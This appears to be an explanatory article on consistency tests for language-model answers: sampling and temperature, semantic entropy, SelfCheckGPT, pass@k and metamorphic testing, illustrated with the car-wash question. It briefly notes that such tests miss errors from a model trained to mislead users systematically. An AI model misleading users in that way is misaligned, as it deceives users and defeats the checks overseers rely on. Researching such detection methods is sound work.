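# Consistency tests for AI answers: what they measure and why a consistent answer can be wrong

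## What do "consistent" and "correct" mean for a model's answers?

A consistency test is a way to evaluate an AI model's answer without looking up the correct one. The tester asks the model the question again, in the same or different words, and checks whether the answer stays the same. The models are large language models, which generate the text in chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers use these tests to detect false statements, and many users run an informal version whenever they regenerate an answer they doubt.

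In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a version with 100 metres to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model recommended walking, and in 20 separate trials with the same wording it never recommended driving.

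The replies gave the same advice for different reasons. Across all the failures in Jo's experiment, most replies treated the question as one of distance, some added that walking saves fuel, and about a tenth acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. Many models make this mistake. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. A tester who saw only Jo's 20 replies and didn't know what a car wash is for would find no disagreement that suggested an error.

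### Why answers vary at all

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. Different draws lead to different replies. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the replies differ. The software divides every score z by T before converting it, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

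Li and colleagues read such probabilities from seven models with public weights. They made each model answer immediately and compared the probability of "walk" with that of "drive". Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability on all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Among those six models, the average difference in log probability ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to one).

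If a model favours "walk" over "drive" by odds of 9 to 1, nine draws in ten come out as "walk" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the gap doubles and the odds rise to about 81 to 1, and at 0 every draw is "walk". Lowering the temperature does not change the model, but it makes the answers agree more and, in this case, makes them slightly worse, because the occasional "drive" disappears. Jo chose 0.7 because a setting of 0 would have pushed the results towards all or nothing. Real replies run to many tokens, and an early draw can affect everything after it, so the effect on a full reply is less simple than in this one-word case. A temperature of 0 also does not guarantee identical answers in practice. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which compared models with people on questions about invented words, found that models running on cloud services still varied somewhat from run to run at that setting.

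A model's *answer distribution* for a question is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer. Its *modal answer* is the one it gives most often. For the model above, the distribution is 90% "walk" and 10% "drive", so the modal answer is "walk".

Consistency and correctness depend on the prompt and settings as well as the model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn. The model recommended driving in all 100 trials. With the same instruction inside a longer prompt, like those in commercial products, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials under one version and 6 of 20 under another.

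### Four combinations

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, while consistency depends only on whether several answers agree with one another. An answer can therefore be right or wrong whether or not it is consistent with the others.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer each time** | Car wash, with the step-by-step instruction: "drive" in 100 trials of 100 | Car wash, bare question: "drive" in none of 20 trials |
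| **Different answers** | "Name a prime number between 10 and 20": 17, then 11, then 13 | A computer scientist's birthday: 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January |

The birthday example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). All three dates were wrong, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Repeating the question reveals errors here because a person has only one birthday. If the model gives three different dates, the tester can tell that at least two are false without knowing the real one.

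As the prime numbers show, that inference holds only when a question has a single right answer, and many questions have several. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two further causes of harmless variation. A question may be ambiguous, so the model interprets it differently from one sample to the next, or the model may have no preference among the options. The paper cites an experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, which suggests that some of the earlier variation came from the forced choice.

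Graham and colleagues then wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes and sampled 20 replies to each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position in all 20 replies on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. So a count of disagreements means little until someone has checked what kind of question produced them.

Some distributions of answers fit none of the four cells. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sometimes named the protein variant KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which is right, and sometimes named KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Classifying questions rather than single answers requires a rule for such cases. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a model "sure" of a question if at least nine of ten answers match, and counts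 an "unsure" question as right if the correct choice is among the most frequent answers. These labels are conventions, and the paper notes that a sure answer can be wrong.

The tester also has to decide what counts as the same answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" plainly agree. Farquhar and colleagues treat two replies as the same answer if each implies the other, which works well unless the replies differ in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes said 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method counted these as two answers and flagged a correct reply as suspect.

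### Reliability and validity, bias and variance

People who design psychological tests have long had names for these two properties. A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives much the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are not valid measurements of weight. Putting a known weight on the scale would reveal the error, while standing on it again would not.

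Statistics puts numbers on the distinction. The average squared error of repeated measurements splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the gap between the average reading and the truth, and *variance* is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average. Suppose a person weighs 70 kilos. The steady scale reads 72 every time, so its bias is 2 and its variance is 0. An erratic scale reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Both scales have a squared error of 4, so they are equally bad by that measure. But repeated weighing reveals only the erratic scale's error, and averaging the readings corrects only that error.

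Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split between bias and variance to language models. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and, in most experiments, drew at least 30 answers to each question. Bias is then the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to scatter among the options. The arithmetic is more involved for multiple-choice questions, because options such as A and C have no average, but Graham and colleagues worked out an approximation. If g is the share of samples that give the right answer and m is the share that give the most common answer, then, up to a constant factor, the error is 1 − g, the bias part is m − g and the variance part is 1 − m. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine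 and the right answer once, seven eighths of its error is bias.

The main measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* is the share of error that comes from variance, and Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models reasoned for longer. A model that is right eight times in nine has no bias under the formula, so its one error counts entirely as variance and its share is 1, the maximum. Graham and colleagues object that a steady and mostly correct model therefore scores as completely incoherent. They reanalysed three families of open models on hard questions, using other measures such as how often two samples disagree, and found the largest model in each family more consistent than the smallest. Their objection seems right if readers take the share as a measure of how much a model varies. It is weaker if they use the share only to describe the kind of error a model makes when it is wrong.

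The word "consistent" can mislead here because its statistical meaning involves the truth. A *consistent estimator* is a procedure whose result approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. When a language model is sampled repeatedly, the frequencies of its answers approach the model's own answer distribution. The most frequent answer is therefore a consistent estimator of the model's most likely answer, provided that one answer is strictly the most likely, but that answer may be false. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, "walk", nine times in ten and the right answer, "drive", one time in ten. If the tester takes the most frequent of eleven draws, the result is "drive" only about three times in ten thousand. Researchers also call this kind of vote among one model's samples "self-consistency".

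### Testing without an answer key

Checking an answer against the world would show whether it is correct, but often nobody can do this, or it costs too much. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method for new questions whose answers people may not know. Even when people know the answers, making an answer key takes work. To get 100 everyday scenarios like the car wash one, Li and colleagues recruited 22 raters at $35 an hour, had five of them judge every version of 141 candidate scenarios, and discarded 41. A false answer can also look plausible to judges who don't know enough about the subject. Farquhar and colleagues present their work as progress on part of this problem, which the field calls scalable oversight. A consistency test avoids all these obstacles because it requires only the model.

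Researchers still need questions with known answers to find out whether such a test works. They usually measure its performance with the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). The test gives each answer a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect test reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the test tends to give right answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues' test, semantic entropy, measures how widely a model's answers spread in meaning. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

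That average combines *stable errors*, where the model gives the same wrong answer in all or nearly all repetitions, with *unstable errors*, where the wrong answer changes or disappears when someone asks again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as stable, or "self-consistent" in their terms, only if the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on unstable errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on stable ones, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

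The low figures follow almost directly from the definition of a stable error. If all the samples agree, their spread is zero, and no right answer can have a smaller spread. A stable error can therefore tie with a right answer, but it can look more suspect only if a fresh set of samples happens to vary more. So a detector's overall AUROC depends on the mix of errors in the test set. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, Tan and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.46 for stable errors and 0.88 for unstable ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give roughly 0.67, and the same detector would score much higher on a set with few stable errors.

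The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the temperature. A model with odds of 9 to 1 for "walk" at temperature 1 gives that answer in 15 straight draws about 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it does so about 83% of the time. Counts of stable errors are comparable only if the sampling settings match.

### Two uses of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" is often used in this field, but it has different meanings in different papers. Farquhar and colleagues apply it to claims that are wrong and *arbitrary*, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in the same way. Kim, Gal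 and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, apply it to confident errors that *persist*, meaning that no rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the right answer. Yarin Gal co-wrote both this paper and Farquhar and colleagues'.

A model that gives a new wrong birthday at every attempt, however the tester phrases the question, confabulates in both senses. The wrong answer about sotorasib is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues but not for Kim and colleagues, because the model can give the right answer on another attempt. A misconception that a model asserts under every phrasing is a confabulation only for Kim and colleagues. When a paper reports that a method detects confabulations, the reader has to check the definition to learn whether the method catches the errors that repetition exposes or the ones it misses.

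## What does asking the same question again measure?

In a repeated-query test, the tester fixes the prompt and settings, samples n answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes a score from the groups. Each answer should come from a new conversation, because a model may copy an earlier answer that is still in the conversation. The simplest score is *repeat agreement*, which is how often the model gives the same answer when the question is worded identically.

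The nine-in-ten rule from *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* is a simple version of this procedure. The questions are multiple-choice, so two answers match if they give the same letter, and nobody has to judge whether they mean the same thing. The test can stop early if the first three answers are all different letters, because nine of the ten can no longer match.

### The agreement formula

Suppose a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ. Two independent draws both produce that answer with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Adding this up over all the possible answers gives the chance that the two draws agree:

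agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The model in the earlier example answers "walk", which is wrong, 90% of the time and "drive", which is right, the other 10%. Two of its answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Both are wrong in 0.81 of all pairs, so about 99% of the agreeing pairs are wrong (0.81 divided by 0.82). If a tester asks twice and believes the answer only when it repeats, about 99% of the answers they believe will be wrong, compared with 90% if they ask once and believe the reply.

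If we swap the two answers, so that the model says "drive" nine times in ten, agreement is still 0.82 because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. But now 99% of the agreeing pairs are right. Keeping only the answers that repeat favours whatever the model says most often, and a majority vote has the same effect with more samples.

In practice the tester doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate agreement by counting matching pairs. If nine of ten answers are "walk", 36 of the 45 possible pairs match, so the estimate is 80%. Such estimates stay fairly stable when the test is repeated. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 50 answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to every question in six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and randomly split each question's answers into two halves of 25. The questions the model often got right in one half were mostly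 the ones it often got right in the other, with a rank correlation of at least 0.85. The two halves for one question also resembled each other more than they resembled the halves for other questions. Repeated sampling therefore measures a real property of a model and a question, and is reliable in the psychologists' sense.

### What a run of identical answers establishes

Often the tester sees no disagreement at all. If the model gives some answer with probability p, it gives that answer n times in a row with probability pⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every p for which such a run would have had less than a 5% chance. The chance that the next answer will differ is then at most

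1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After two identical answers, this bound is about 78%, so the tester has learned almost nothing. It falls to 26% after ten identical answers, 18% after fifteen and 3% after a hundred. To get it below 1%, the tester needs 299. Jo's model never recommended driving in 20 replies, which gives a bound of 14%, so the model could still recommend driving one time in eight.

Strictly, the bound applies only to an answer the tester chose before the test. If the tester accepts any repeated answer, a model with many possible answers can produce a match in several ways, and for n = 2 the true confidence can be well below 95%. The difference is negligible when n is 10 or more.

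The bound limits how often the model will give another answer, not how likely its present answer is to be false. If the model replies "walk" ten times out of ten, "walk" probably makes up at least 74% of its answer distribution, and the same would be true of "Paris" after ten such replies to a question about the capital of France. To infer from this repetition whether an answer is correct, the tester has to know how often this model is right when it repeats itself on questions of that kind, and asking the same question more times can't show that.

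### Caches and temperature zero

The calculation also assumes that the n answers are separate draws from one distribution. A commercial service may break this assumption without the tester noticing if it caches replies, sending the same stored text whenever a prompt is repeated. Ten requests then return ten copies of a single draw, and the tester believes the bound is 26% when it is actually 95%. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* gives undisclosed caches as a reason to test only open models, which the researchers could run themselves. Some services store only their processing of the prompt and still draw a fresh reply each time, so their replies remain separate draws. A tester who has to use a commercial service can check for identical long replies at a high temperature, which are unlikely to be separate draws.

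The opposite problem arises at a temperature of 0, where the replies should be identical but sometimes are not. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether a server processes it alone or with other requests. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each 0.4 is lost in the rounding, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001.

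*LLM-42* (2026) explains how the effect can change the reply. A busy server handles requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on who else is using the service. The chips' routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. This shifts the model's scores slightly, and the shifts accumulate from layer to layer and token to token. If two tokens were almost tied, the model may now pick the other one, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice.

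Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because the routines can give exactly the same result each time for the same batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab with pointing this out in 2025. The results vary because a request can land in a different batch each time. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since the seed controls only the random draws. The remedy is to write routines whose results do not depend on the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that use such routines and produce outputs identical to the last bit across repeated runs, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some model-serving software has begun to adopt them. The latter paper also cites work in which the type and number of chips also changed reasoning models' answers, and even their accuracy, at a temperature of 0.

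Repeating a question at temperature 0 therefore mostly tests the server. On a system with the new routines, every answer repeats exactly, including the wrong ones. Repetition also doesn't show how close the alternatives came. For a one-word answer, a model with odds of 51 to 49 for its top answer repeats it as consistently as a model with odds of a million to one.

Even when a model answers consistently, other answers can be close in probability. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested the OpenAI models of the time on number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The models' average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, and the more capable models were more consistent. Token probabilities showed that the models usually still gave substantial weight to other continuations.

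### SelfCheckGPT

Longer replies need a different comparison, because two biographies of the same person rarely match word for word. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compared replies sentence by sentence. They wanted a method for services such as ChatGPT, which at the time gave users the text but not the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives most of the probability to "footballer", because its training text mentions Messi so often. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, and each sample may name a different one. Details that a model makes up should therefore change from sample to sample, while details it has learned should stay the same. This argument covers errors that come from ignorance, but not false claims that appeared many times in the training text, which the model would repeat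 as consistently as "footballer".

The algorithm first generates the passage to check, at a temperature of 0. It then generates 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. In the best-performing variant, a language model judges whether each of the 20 passages supports a given sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If five passages support a sentence and 15 do not, the sentence scores 0.75.

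Four other variants replace the question to the language model with a check that takes less computation or is more mechanical. One uses a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions. Another measures the similarity of sentences, and a third generates multiple-choice questions from the original passage and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The fourth, which takes the least computation, finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples, on the theory that a word that appears only once or twice in 20 passages is probably made up.

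Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the sentences that score as most suspect are false. Random scores would reach 73, the percentage of false sentences. The best variant reached 93, compared with 88 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. In the harder task of picking out the accurate sentences, it reached 67, compared with 27 for random scores.

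These results were impressive in 2023, but they come from a model that got most of its sentences at least partly wrong. Some passages had nothing to do with the real person. Invented passages like these change each time the model answers, which makes them easier for the method to catch. It would be a mistake to apply the figures to a model whose few remaining errors are of another kind.

In a side experiment, the researchers kept the best variant but replaced its 20 samples with a single outside text, the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation between its scores for whole passages and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Going from four samples to 20 had raised it only from 0.76 to 0.78. Not every variant gained from the outside text, and the word-counting one did much worse with it because one paragraph contains too few words to count.

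### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues proposed for shorter answers, works on the whole set of samples and does not single out one reply to check. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group them by meaning. A new answer joins a group if a language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges that the new answer and the group's first answer imply each other. An answer that fits no group starts its own.
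3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(C) ln P(C), where P(C) is the probability of group C.

The judge receives the question along with the answers, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. The standard version calculates P(C) by adding up the probabilities the model gave to the sampled texts in the group. A "discrete" version uses the group's share of the samples instead, so it works without access to the probabilities, and it performed about as well.

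In the discrete version, ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Nine "walk" answers and one "drive" answer give −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is about 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. In one example from the paper, the model Llama 2 named a different function for the protein STARD10 in every sample, which produced a high entropy. It answered Portugal each time it was asked which country's national music is fado.

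The tests in 2024 used models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer, so the gain comes from grouping answers by meaning. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They tested claims separately because a model that rewrites a whole paragraph may mention a person's family in one version and profession in the next, and this change of topic doesn't indicate an error.

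Farquhar and colleagues say their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", as when a model makes systematic reasoning errors or has been trained in a way that leads it to mislead users systematically. The AUROC still counts every wrong answer, including those the method was never meant to catch, so they regard it as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors. Tan and colleagues' figures for stable errors fit that reading, since they were close to what guessing would give.

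Later descriptions tend to omit this qualification. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for medical readers, presents an answer with low semantic entropy as more trustworthy and the method as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Low-entropy answers are right more often than high-entropy ones, but a safety gate is applied to individual answers, and this one would let through any false claim about a drug that the model makes every time.

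### How many questions do models answer consistently?

The ten-repetition study appeared in its final form in March 2026. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, found that small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), typically answer 50% to 85% of multiple-choice questions consistently. The earlier version, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put the range at 50% to 80%. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters did far better. The earlier version gives these results for general-knowledge questions under the nine-in-ten rule:

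| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at 1.0 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 11% | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 34% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |

Consistency can change a lot without much change in accuracy. Raising the temperature cut the share of questions that DeepSeek 7B answered consistently by more than half, but lowered its accuracy by only two points. Overall scores can also hide changes in individual answers. When the researchers ran the whole set of questions ten times, the small models in the table scored within about half a percentage point of their average in a typical run, even though many individual answers had changed.

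The researchers note that the larger models may be consistent partly because they saw the questions during training. All five models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are not a guide to current models.

The nine-in-ten rule is also less strict than it sounds under its earlier name, "0.99-consistency". A model that gives its most common answer 99% of the time will almost always pass, but so will many less steady models. The model that says "walk" 90% of the time gives at least nine matching answers in about 74% of such tests, and each time it would count as "sure" of a wrong answer.

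### Scores that need an answer key

Two other scores based on repetition look similar but measure correctness. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

The tester can't compute either without knowing which answers are correct. The two car-wash models from earlier show what the key adds:

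| | "Walk" 90%, "drive" 10% | "Drive" 90%, "walk" 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two answers | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pass@4 | 0.34 | 0.9999 |
| pass^4 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |

The scores that don't need an answer key are the same for both models. Scores that use a key show that the model that usually says "walk" has about a one in three chance of answering correctly at least once in four attempts, and almost no chance of being right all four times.

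Over a whole set of questions, the gap between pass@k and pass^k shows whether a model's errors vary between attempts or repeat. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, while another always gets nine questions in ten right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. Both have an accuracy of 90%. The first has a pass@4 of nearly 100% and a pass^4 of 66%, while the second scores 90% on both. A test without an answer key would find disagreement across the first model's answers but none in the second's.

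Current leading models are closer to the first pattern, at least on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They all reached 100% on the family version of pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass^4, which requires consistent success. The failures look like lapses on tasks that these models can do.

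Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The exam is also harder than a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general.

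The best score on the strict measure was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas concludes that the best model still fails about one easy question in thirteen. However, the score is calculated per family of four, so the failure rate for a single question is lower.

### Asking again on another day

All these tests treat the model as fixed, but when people return to a chatbot days later, the company may have updated the model or the chatbot may find different web pages. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), fact checkers and data scientists at the British charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for consistency, factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. The questions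 ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

Only a handful of cases showed clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other faults stood out more. Several models presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an error a chatbot can repeat every day without contradicting itself. Some presented outdated information as current. The right answer to a question about a policy or a benefit rate may change over ten weeks, and a chatbot that keeps giving the old answer would then score perfectly on repeat agreement, while one that switches to the new answer would be counted as inconsistent.

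## What does rewording the question add?

Repeating a question draws more answers from the same distribution. Rewording it changes the prompt, so the model computes new scores and the answers come from a new distribution. A wrong answer might have a probability of 99% under one wording and 20% under another, and a tester who only repeats the first wording would never learn this. *Reframing agreement* is how often the answer stays the same when the tester rewords the question without changing its meaning.

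### One question, four reframings

A tester can change the wording, the order of the options, the names and numbers, the format or the language. Suppose a tester tries four such changes on the car-wash question with two models that both say "walk" in the original wording. The replies in this table are hypothetical:

| Change | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | walk | walk |
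| Wording | My car is dirty. To get it cleaned at the car wash 50 metres from here, do I go on foot or by car? | drive | walk |
| Order of options | I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I drive or walk? | walk | walk |
| Number | I want to wash my car. The car wash is 80 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | walk | walk |
| Language | Je veux laver ma voiture. La station de lavage est à 50 mètres. Dois-je y aller à pied ou en voiture ? | drive | walk |

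Five answers make ten pairs. Model A's answers match in four of them, so its reframing agreement is 40%. Its error depends on the wording, and the disagreement shows that some of the answers must be wrong, but not which ones. Here the wrong answer is still the more frequent. Model B's agreement is 100% because it gives the same wrong answer all five times. Six of the seven models that Li and colleagues tested were like Model B and favoured "walk" under every phrasing.

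Each change can expose a different weakness. A model that always picks option A in a multiple-choice test has perfect repeat agreement. If the tester rotates the four options and compares the text of the chosen options instead of their letters, the same model gives four different answers. The tester can also change the format by asking for a single word or placing the question inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a longer prompt largely undid the effect of the step-by-step instruction.

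### Changes that should alter the answer

None of the changes in the table should alter the right answer, but a tester can also make a change that should alter it in a known way. This idea comes from software testing, where engineers often lack a "test oracle", a way of telling whether a program's output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), which Chen, Cheung and Yiu first issued as a technical report in 1998, proposes a method that doesn't need one. The tester starts from a test that the program seems to have passed, derives a new input from it, and checks whether the new output relates to the old one as it should.

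Take a program that finds the shortest route between two towns. It returns 12 kilometres, and nobody has time to check every possible route. If all the roads are two-way, the return trip should also be 12 kilometres. If the tester doubles the length of every road on the map, the answer should be 24. In symbols, if f is the program, t is the change to the input x, and g is the change that should follow in the output, the tester checks that

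f(t(x)) = g(f(x))

For the return trip, as for a paraphrase, g changes nothing. For the doubled map, g multiplies by two.

The two checks catch different faults. A program that returns 12 for every input passes the first and fails the second. But a program that underestimates every road's length by 10% passes both, because its wrong answers relate to one another exactly as the right ones would.

The car-wash question has a relation of the second kind. If the person wants to buy a sponge at the car wash instead of washing the car, walking 50 metres becomes the sensible choice. If Model B says "walk" to this question too, a tester who knows that the two answers should differ has found an error that all four reframings missed.

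A tester only has to understand a question to paraphrase it, but needs to know something about the subject to predict how the answer should change. *Metamorphic Testing* acknowledges that the method generally requires such knowledge. In the car wash example, anyone who knows that the answers should differ probably knows both answers already. The method is more useful for sums and routes, where it is much easier to know how two answers should be related than to know the answers themselves.

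### From ParaRel to GSM-Symbolic

Early reframing tests for language models mostly used changes that should not affect the answer. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 English sentence patterns covering 38 relations. Each pattern has a blank for the model to fill. For a relation such as birthplace, the patterns might be "Marie Curie was born in ___" and "Marie Curie's place of birth is ___". All the models they tested had poor consistency, although it varied widely between relations.

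ParaRel takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database. As *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, ParaRel measures consistency only for relations with a single right answer per subject. This avoids penalising a model for naming two different prime numbers, or two languages that a person speaks. The model must choose from a fixed list of candidates for each relation. This makes answers easy to compare, but two guesses from a short list can match by luck.

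The score is the share of matching pairs, as in the car-wash table, where n wordings give n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. *UniArk* (2024) gives this formula but objects that it counts matches whether or not the predictions are true. A model that answered "Paris" for everyone's birthplace would get a perfect score. *UniArk* therefore adds a second measure that counts consistency only among correct predictions, which requires an answer key.

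*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the test to other languages. Two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, were about as consistent in English as a comparable English-only model, but considerably less consistent in other languages. These models are far weaker than today's, so the result mainly suggests that a consistency score measured in English may not apply to other languages.

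In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues moved from facts to arithmetic, turning 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, into templates. According to *LPDS* (2026), which reuses the templates, each one replaces names, numbers and other details with variables, limits the values they can take, and includes a step-by-step procedure for solving the problem.

A template of this kind might be "[name] buys n boxes of p pencils and gives away g pencils. How many are left?" The solution is n × p − g. With 4 boxes of 6 pencils and 5 given away, 19 are left, whatever the person's name. With 7 boxes of 8 and 5 still given away, the answer is 51. A model that had memorised the first version from its training text might still answer 19. Changing the numbers would expose this, but repeating the original problem wouldn't, and rewording it might not.

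GSM-Symbolic's template calculates the right answer to every version of a question, so the test can measure whether a model stays correct across versions. ParaRel's consistency score measures only whether the model's answers match each other.

### Errors that another prompt corrects

Kim and colleagues used an answer key to find out what happens to wrong answers when the prompt changes. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, to answer short factual questions without looking anything up. They combined up to 30 paraphrases of each question with three slightly different instructions to answer briefly and five sampling settings, which makes up to 450 combinations per question. One sampling setting was greedy decoding, and the other four varied the temperature and how many unlikely tokens the software could draw.

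Kim and colleagues then sorted the questions that a model had failed to answer correctly in their original form:

- If at least one combination produced the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*.
- If every combination produced a wrong answer and the model never expressed doubt, it is a *confabulation*, in the sense of a persistent error.
- If the model was never right but said at least once that it didn't know or wasn't sure, the case counts as *expressed uncertainty*.

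The first name comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The researchers then added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten variants of each question, the shares were:

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
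|---|---|---|---|
| Three brief-answer instructions | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With "I don't know" instruction added | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The 62% is not a pure measure of rewording, because it includes errors that a change of instruction or sampling setting corrected.

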